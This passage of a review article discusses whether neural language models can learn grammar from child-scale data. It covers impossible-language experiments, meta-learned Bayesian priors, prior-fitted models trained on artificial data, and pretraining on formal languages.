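Xiulin Yang and colleagues also tried adding three biases to small transformers trained on 10 million words. They first trained one network on strings of matching brackets, which might prepare it for phrases inside phrases. In another, a parsing program guided the network's attention along the grammatical links between words. In a third, they penalised attention to distant words and reduced the penalty by 40 per cent with each pass through the text, to imitate a young child's growing memory.

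The parsing program helped most on broad tests of grammar. On POSH-Bench, it improved results for questions and binding but not for islands, where brackets combined with the memory limit worked best. No single bias helped with everything. The researchers tried only one version of each bias, so different settings might work better.

### What this means for children

A network that learned these rules from ten million words of speech would show, as an ideal Bayesian learner would, that learning them doesn't require innate grammar, even if children learn differently. So far networks have only partly done this, with some success on islands and binding and almost none on questions.

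Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, similarly conclude that networks trained on up to 100 million words have neither disproved the argument from the poverty of the stimulus nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. On a broad test of English grammar, the best network they reviewed scored 81 per cent after 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, while people score about 90.

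Bazin and colleagues also point out that the word counts understate how much training the networks get. Researchers usually train a network on the same text several times. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, while a child hears each sentence once. Some researchers defend the repetition by arguing that people can learn from their memories of what they have heard, but nobody knows whether children remember sentences well enough to make the comparison fair.

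A network's failure to learn is harder to interpret than its success. A network might do worse than a child because it lacks innate grammar, but it also lacks almost everything else a child has, including other people to talk to and any idea of what they mean. It can't see either, but that probably isn't the main problem, since blind children learn to talk. To show that innate grammar is what the network needs, researchers would have to add it and find that the network then learned like a child. The parsing program was a step in this direction, and it helped with some rules but not others.

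### English with impossible rules

Another way to look for a network's biases is to train it on languages that people supposedly can't learn. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. If so, the programs' priors must be very different from ours.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering English text and training small GPT-2 networks on each version from random weights. They made three kinds of change, which can be illustrated with "he cleans his very messy bookshelf":

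- **Shuffling.** Some versions put the words in a random order. Others used a fixed rule, such as taking every second word first: "he his messy cleans very bookshelf". The most elaborate rule scrambled all sentences of the same length in the same way, with a different scrambling for each length.
- **Reversing.** One version ran every sentence backwards. Another reversed only the part after a randomly placed marker.
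- **Counting.** The verb lost its ending, and a separate marker showed whether it was singular or plural. In the version closest to English, the marker came right after the verb. In the others, it came four words or four tokens later. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads.)

GPT-2 learned ordinary English, or the version closest to it, faster than any of the altered versions. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by shuffles that depended on sentence length. Shuffling words within small groups caused less difficulty, and GPT-2 learned reversed sentences and counting rules almost as well as English.

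In a closer test of the counting rules, the networks could predict the marker in all three versions, but did so best when it came right after the verb. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. English has this property, and most of the changes weaken it. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment never compares an impossible rule with one based on phrases. "Right after the verb" is also a rule about position, so the comparison shows that GPT-2 predicts the marker better over short distances, not that it has a bias towards rules based on phrases.

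In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of similar changes on larger models. The table shows how much each change raised a model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) |
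|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | +84% | +92% | +39% |
| Scrambling that depends on length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Every second word first | +30% | +15% | +10% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +33% | +13% | +1% |
| Reversal after a marker | +10% | +7% | +3% |

Apart from random order, the changes made less difference to the larger models. But Llama and Qwen had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered English, so they could use what they had learned about English and only had to learn how it had changed. These results therefore reflect a prior that came from experience, and are little evidence of the biases of an untrained network.

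### Nine languages and no clear boundary

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with English and eight other languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They compared each language with six altered versions of it, making 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about what chance would predict. In most cases the two learning curves were almost identical.

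Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences, or swapping just the first and third words, made it slightly easier in seven. No level of difficulty separated real languages from impossible ones, because unaltered Russian and Italian were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven languages.

This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-2 generally learns human languages more easily. However, the coin-toss comparison counts a tiny difference the same as a large one, and changing the first three words of a sentence was unlikely to have much effect. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used different training settings. They acknowledge that this could have affected the results, but argue that a measure of human-like bias shouldn't depend on such details.

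### Do impossible languages rule out language models as models of people?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the impossible languages that networks learn easily are the ones that matter. They hold that people have an innate bias that prevents them from learning such languages easily. They conclude that a network that learns even a few of them as easily as English lacks that bias and so can't be an adequate model of how people learn.

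They consider the hard cases uninformative. A random order contains no pattern to learn, and a scrambling that depends on sentence length amounts to a separate random language for each length. Any learner would find these difficult, whatever its biases. The no-free-lunch theorems also guarantee that every learner does badly on something, so finding a language that GPT-2 learns slowly doesn't show that GPT-2 is similar to a person.

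Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the original GPT-2 study, replied in 2026. They point out that all the altered versions of English in that study were harder to learn than English, and deny that the study claimed networks need no linguistic biases. They accept that networks can learn some impossible languages, but don't think a model has to share every human bias to be informative. They think networks show that the biases needed for language can be soft and can also be useful outside language, as information locality is.

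They also question whether people meet the standard that Bowers and Mitchell set for networks. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Defenders of innate grammar cite the same experiment because the real and impossible rules activated different parts of the brain. If the difference in brain activity is what matters, learning speed is the wrong thing to compare.

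Bowers and Mitchell are right that GPT-2 isn't a complete model of a human learner, and a preference for nearby words wouldn't explain why people avoid rules based on counting. But even an inaccurate model of people in general can show that a specific rule can be learned with a single bias.

### What learning speed says about a prior

These comparisons are more informative when the change to English is reversible, meaning that each altered sentence corresponds to exactly one original. Someone who knew English and the rule for changing it would then find both languages equally predictable overall, so if a network does worse on the altered version, the difference must come from the network. A random order adds uncertainty that no learner could remove, so a higher perplexity is not evidence of the network's biases.

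Even with reversible changes, similar learning curves don't imply similar priors. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives English a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and backwards English a prior of 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, which makes English more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as probable at the start. As with Solomonoff's prior, there is a limit to the extra bits this learner needs, which is 1,500 however much backwards English it reads. Ziv and colleagues measured GPT-2's progress every 100 batches, and it could have read about 50 million tokens by the first measurement. A difference of 1,500 bits would be far too small to see when spread over that much text.

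A large gap that never closes is also hard to explain by a prior alone. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-2 needed about 0.66 extra bits per token when text was scrambled by length, or 660,000 bits for every million tokens. A Bayesian learner would stop needing these extra bits once it had worked out the rule. GPT-2 probably couldn't find the rule with the training it had, or couldn't represent it well. That is still a bias in the broad sense, but it concerns what the network can compute and how it learns, and more data might not overcome it.

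In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest changing the networks to see which features make them learn more like people. For example, current models can recall long stretches of text almost perfectly, and a weaker memory might strengthen their bias toward nearby words. Kallini and Potts stress that researchers must state exactly how each feature of a network is supposed to correspond to something in people.

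Priors have the most influence when data are scarce or ambiguous, so learning curves over millions of words are a poor way to detect them. The walrus experiments used a better method. Their training sentences fitted two rules, and tests on new sentences showed which one the network had learned. Researchers could do the same with a rule based on phrases and one based on counting words, and then give people the same examples.

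## Can a chosen prior be built into a neural network?

Yang and Piantadosi's program-building learner can acquire aⁿbⁿ from a few strings, but its search is much too slow for millions of words of English. Neural networks can handle that much English, but they need far more examples to learn a simple formal language. A network that began with the learner's prior might do well at both. Researchers could then test a proposed prior on the speech that children hear, instead of toy languages.

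Nobody knows how to write a preference for short grammars directly into a network's weights. Researchers can instead sample languages from a prior and train a network on them. Networks trained this way learn new formal languages faster, but researchers disagree about whether the networks have acquired the prior or something else.

### Finding good starting weights

One method, from *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, preprint 2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025), starts with a prior over formal languages. A program builds each language at random from a few operations, such as joining strings, choosing between them and repeating them. One such language consists of an A, then one or more C's, then either F or B. Repetition can add copies of AB at the start of a string, which gives AB, ABAB and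 so on, or in the middle, which gives AB, AABB and so on (the language aⁿbⁿ). Another operation coordinates two parts of a string, so that the same sequence can occur twice. Languages that take more operations to describe are less probable.

McCoy and Griffiths couldn't reuse Yang and Piantadosi's operations unchanged, because 94.4 per cent of the 10,000 languages they drew from the resulting prior contained only one string. Such languages do little harm to a learner that compares hypotheses, because the data soon eliminate them. But a network that learned from these samples would have spent nearly all its training on trivial cases.

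Next, they drew 25,000 languages from their own prior and used them for meta-learning, which means training a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same kind from little data. For each language, they made a temporary copy of the network, trained the copy on 10 to 200 strings, and tested it on 1,000. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that a copy trained in the same way would make fewer errors. This procedure improves the network's performance after some training on a language, not before.

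For example, suppose a network has a single weight, which should be 2 for language A and 6 for language B, and one step of training moves it halfway to the correct value. If the weight starts at 0, one step takes it to 1 for A and 3 for B, which leaves it off by 1 and 3. If it starts at 4, one step takes it to 3 for A and 5 for B, which leaves it off by only 1 for each. Meta-learning therefore moves the starting weight towards 4, which is close to the correct value for each language though not equal to either.

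The networks were LSTMs, because the method worked less well with transformers. McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary training on all 25,000 languages mixed together, and it gave much worse results. They use meta-learning only to make a network with a known bias, and don't suggest that children get their biases this way.

### Results on formal languages and English

McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 of Yang and Piantadosi's languages, none of which it had seen in meta-learning. It needed only slightly more examples than the Bayesian learner, while an LSTM of the same design with random starting weights needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, and their network took between 10 milliseconds and 2.5 minutes.

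This speed let the researchers train the network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents said to their children, or about 17 months of speech at six million words a year. The invented languages had at most ten symbols and the English collection had 17,096 different words, so the researchers had to replace the network's input and output layers with random ones. The table shows the preprint's perplexities on new sentences. Lower is better, and "units" is the size of the network's internal layers.

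| Training text | Units | Random start | Meta-learned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8.5 million words | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| One-half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The meta-learned start reduced perplexity by 0.4 per cent with all the text, 3 per cent with half of it, and 11 per cent in the last case, which was the largest improvement. A prior should matter most when data are scarce, and the results roughly fit this, but large networks with very little text hardly benefited. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a large network needs some English just to readjust from the invented languages.

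The network with the meta-learned start also did slightly better on four sets of paired sentences that test grammar. On two of these sets, much of the improvement came from sentences with repeated phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without those sentences, the scores were 73.3 per cent against 73.2 on one set and 72.1 against 71.2 on the other. This network's predictions also improved more than the other network's when a sentence came immediately after a copy of itself. Because the prior had operations for repeating and copying, these effects are better evidence than the small change in perplexity that something carried over to English.

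*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the published paper, argues that the simulations do not show a network learning English rapidly. The perplexities in the preprint support this objection. The network with the meta-learned start scored 22.7 with half the text, while the ordinary network scored 19.75 with all of it. Doubling the English text therefore helped much more than the meta-learned start did.

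### When starting weights act like a prior

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes a mathematical correspondence between this kind of meta-learning and hierarchical Bayesian inference, in which the starting weights are the learned prior. To see how this can work in the one-weight network, suppose the weight starts at 4, a single example points to 6, and one step of training moves the weight to 5. A Bayesian learner whose prior is a bell curve centred on 4 would make the same estimate if examples scatter around the true value as widely as the prior spreads around 4, because it would then count the prior and the example equally.

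More training breaks the match. A second step takes the weight to 5.5, a third takes it to 5.75, and eventually it reaches 6, as if there had been no prior. The Bayesian learner needs more evidence to move that far, reaching 5.5 after three examples that average 6 and 5.75 after seven. Starting weights therefore act like a prior only if training stops at the right point, which depends on the amount of data.

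McCoy and Griffiths stopped training their network after 6 passes through a sample of ten strings, or 15 passes through a sample of a hundred. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 55 passes, the network fitted its training strings better but predicted new strings worse. This overfitting occurred in all 56 languages.

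The effect was small in languages where most of the test strings had already appeared in training. In one language, every string is a run of a's whose length is a power of two, and "a" and "aa" made up nearly 96 per cent of the test strings. The overfitting was obvious in another language, where strings start with "a", end with "b" and can have any mixture of the two letters in between. Only six of the 13,717 different strings in its test set had been in the ten-string sample.

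Well and colleagues conclude that the method gives the network no prior. They argue that a prior, in the usual sense, is part of the training objective, along with the likelihood, while here the network is trained only to predict the strings. This definition seems too narrow, since the one-weight example has no prior in its training objective and still matches a Bayesian learner exactly. McCoy and Griffiths had also chosen their starting weights for short training, so poor results after long training are not very surprising.

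However, the researchers chose the number of passes themselves, and the method does not guarantee that this is the number a Bayesian learner would need. Well and colleagues also point out that the proof of the correspondence covers only models much simpler than LSTMs. Even if the starting weights encode some prior, it may not be the one the languages came from.

### What happens with long strings

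McCoy and Griffiths scored their network on the 25 most frequent strings of each language, as Yang and Piantadosi had. For aⁿbⁿ, these are the strings with n from 1 to 25. Well and colleagues tested one of the published networks on every n up to 1,000 and checked whether it predicted the end of the string at the right place. They also measured its average error per symbol. A learner with exactly the right probabilities would have an average error of 0.273.

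| Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on the 25 most frequent strings | Average error | Largest n with the end in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.327 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.291 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.306 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.296 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 0.295 | 45 |

After training on ten strings, none with an n above 4, the network could find the end of a string with 51 a's and 51 b's, so it had clearly learned more than a list of those strings. But it had not learned the rule that Yang and Piantadosi's learner found, which works for any n. Ten thousand times as much data didn't help. Beyond its limit, the network predicted the end too early, by a margin that grew with n.

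These failures would rarely matter when predicting ordinary strings. In this version of aⁿbⁿ, each string has a one-in-three chance of stopping at each step, so only about one in five million has an n above 38. Strings that rare can't explain the average error, which was at least 6 per cent above the ideal in every row, so the network's probabilities must have been slightly wrong for common strings too. McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on an earlier version of this comment, but they don't appear to have published a reply.

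### A prior or a counter?

An imprecise counter would produce errors like these, because small mistakes would add up as the string got longer. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the network gains counters from meta-learning. On their account, it builds internal mechanisms that many languages require and reuses them, without acquiring a preference for simple languages.

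To test this, they generated 5,000 formal languages with description lengths spread evenly between 0 and 100. They meta-trained some LSTMs on mostly simple languages and others on mostly complex ones. If the networks were acquiring the prior behind their training languages, the second group should have been worse at learning simple languages afterwards. Both groups did much better than networks with random starting weights, with no clear difference between the two groups.

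Goodale and colleagues then used only one language for meta-learning, changing which symbols stood for a and b each time so that the network couldn't rely on particular symbols. Networks meta-trained on a single context-free or context-sensitive language learned other languages at least as well as those meta-trained on 5,000. Meta-training on a single regular language, which requires no counting, made little difference. The networks meta-trained on one language could still learn others, whereas a Bayesian learner whose prior gave all its probability to aⁿbⁿcⁿ could not.

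Goodale and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GRUs, a similar recurrent network that can't keep an exact count. The GRUs got no benefit from meta-learning, as the counter explanation predicts. The evidence is still indirect, because they did not look for counters inside the networks. They also acknowledge that their complex languages were only moderately complex, since there is no limit to how complex a language can be.

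A counter is still an inductive bias, because it makes every language that involves counting easier to learn, much as adding a symbol for counting to the learner's grammar notation would. McCoy and Griffiths's network may therefore have acquired something like the operations in their prior. The experiments with simple and complex languages give no sign that such networks also acquire a preference for using as few operations as possible.

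### Predicting from endlessly many sources

The second route to a chosen prior is to train one network to predict sequences from a huge number of different sources, without telling it which source each sequence comes from. Researchers then freeze the weights. When the network reads a sequence from a new language, it learns only through its internal activity, as it uses the earlier symbols to predict the later ones.

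Training of this kind pushes the network towards Bayesian predictions. Suppose half the sources produce "a" 90 per cent of the time and the other half produce it 30 per cent of the time. Among a million sequences, about 405,000 from the first kind of source and 45,000 from the second will begin with "aa". Of these 450,000 sequences, about 378,000, or 84 per cent, will have another "a" next. A Bayesian learner would get the same answer by calculating a posterior probability of 0.9 for the first kind of source and using it to weight the two predictions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84). A network that learns to predict the next symbol as accurately as possible will also give "a" a probability of 84 per cent, even though nobody has calculated a posterior.

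For small problems, researchers can check how closely a network approaches the Bayesian answer. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) did this in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, using a game in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and guess which others belong with them. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, most people would expect 20 but not 53. An existing Bayesian model of the game has 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "numbers from 50 to 60". Lake and colleagues trained a transformer on 100,000 rounds drawn from this model. On new sets of numbers, the transformer's predictions correlated with the exact Bayesian ones at 0.997.

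This is much more direct evidence of a transferred prior than similar scores on common strings, but it doesn't show that people have the same prior. The Bayesian model's correlation with people's answers was only 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the network after Lake and colleagues trained it further on human answers. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigned "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but people mostly missed this pattern. Fitting the Bayesian model's prior to people's answers raised its correlation only to 0.67, so the prior wasn't its only problem.

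### A language model that trained on no real language

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) applied this approach to real text. They trained their Prior-Fitted Language Model, a transformer with about 300 million weights, on 150 billion bytes of artificial data.

Each artificial "language" is a small random machine that stores 8 to 32 numbers between −1 and 1. At every step, the machine recalculates most of these numbers from some of the others, using randomly chosen formulas and sometimes a little random noise. A few numbers change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates longer-range patterns. The machine then outputs one byte. Each of its eight bits depends on whether one of the first eight numbers is in the upper or lower half of its range. Every training sequence came from a new machine. The machines have no words or grammatical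 rules, but their output resembles real text in some ways. For example, a few symbols are much more common than the rest, and symbols hundreds of places apart are related.

After training, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A model that treats every byte as equally likely needs 8 bits to encode each one. After a million bytes of a language, this model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, which a child who hears six million words a year would hear in 12 days. The figures for different languages aren't directly comparable, because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

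This shows that a prior with nothing specific to language can support a lot of learning from a modest amount of text, although the researchers did choose the prior's settings by how well the resulting models predicted natural language. The prior is also very broad. The same model compressed computer code, proteins, DNA, piano music and recorded speech better than standard compression programs did. But it did no better than guessing at the binary digits of π, even after a million digits. A short program can generate those digits, so a learner with Solomonoff's prior would eventually predict them.

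The theory guarantees good predictions on average over the machines in the prior, but none of those machines produced Wikipedia. In the number game, researchers could compare the network with the exact Bayesian answer. Nobody can calculate that answer here, so the model may be close to the ideal learner for its prior, or it may have found useful shortcuts.

The results also provide very little evidence about grammar, which Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich didn't test. A model can save many bits by learning how words are spelled, which words often go together and which names recur in an article. On computer code, a compression program that predicts each byte from the last few got down to 1.82 bits per byte, compared with 1.54 for the Prior-Fitted Language Model.

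A rule of grammar, by contrast, can have almost no effect on the average. If ten sentences in a million bytes depended on knowing which auxiliary to move in a question, and knowing the rule saved five bits each time, the average would fall by 0.00005 bits per byte. A better test would be whether the model, after processing a million bytes of English, gives a higher probability to "is the boy who is smiling happy?" than to "is the boy who smiling is happy?"

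### Formal languages before English

A simpler method is to train a language model first on a formal language and then on ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) got the best results from strings of brackets in which every bracket has a partner but pairs may cross, as in "([)]". A transformer with a billion weights that was trained on these strings first needed 33 per cent less training in total to predict English as well as one trained only on ordinary text.

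Preliminary training on random strings made the networks worse at English, and so did too much training on brackets. In smaller networks, preliminary training on any of four formal languages improved scores on a broad test of English grammar, while the same amount of extra English did not. Hu and colleagues also found that parts of the network that developed during the bracket training remained important for English grammar, which fits Goodale and colleagues' account of reusable mechanisms.

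Training on more English seems to erase most of the advantage in grammar that a network gains from earlier training on formal tasks. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four networks on about 100 billion tokens of English. They had first trained one on logical proofs, one on brackets and one on procedures such as sorting, and had given the fourth no earlier training. By the end, the earlier training on proofs or brackets had reduced perplexity by only 1 per cent, from 11.18 to 11.07, and all four networks had similar grammar scores. This is what one would expect if the earlier training acts like a prior.

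The network that had practised on proofs kept a larger advantage on 17 other tasks, including reading comprehension. It averaged 87 per cent, compared with 77 for the network without practice. However, Cheng and colleagues included only tasks on which at least one of the networks with practice had reached 80 per cent, and this selection may have favoured those networks.

Training a network on a formal language first gives researchers less control over its prior than the other methods. They choose the language, but they don't specify the probabilities that the network should assign to other languages afterwards.

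### Putting description length into the objective

Researchers can also include a prior in the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, counts only the bits needed to encode the data. Well and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can favour wrong solutions over right ones for formal languages. In the earlier example of a learner that hears "ab" and "aabb", cross-entropy alone would favour the list of strings over the rule for aⁿbⁿ. The objective favours the rule only when it also counts the length of the grammar.

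For a network, the equivalent of a grammar's length is the number of bits needed to write down its connections and weights. A weight with ten decimal places takes more bits than a weight of 1/2. Training a network to minimise the total would favour an exact counter with a few simple weights over an elaborate approximation, and training wouldn't need to stop early to avoid overfitting. Nur Lan and Roni Katzir, who co-wrote the comment with Well, have worked on this approach.

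The prior can also be learned but kept explicit. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, use a collection of datasets to learn a probability distribution over a network's weights, instead of a single set of starting weights. This distribution is a prior in Well and colleagues' sense, although it is defined over weights and not directly over languages.

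The main obstacle to using description length is searching for good weights. Ordinary training makes tiny changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error. But a tiny change can turn a weight that takes few bits to write down into one that takes many, so description length changes in jumps and gives training no direction to follow. For this reason, Goodale and colleagues consider such measures unsuitable for ordinary training and for large networks.
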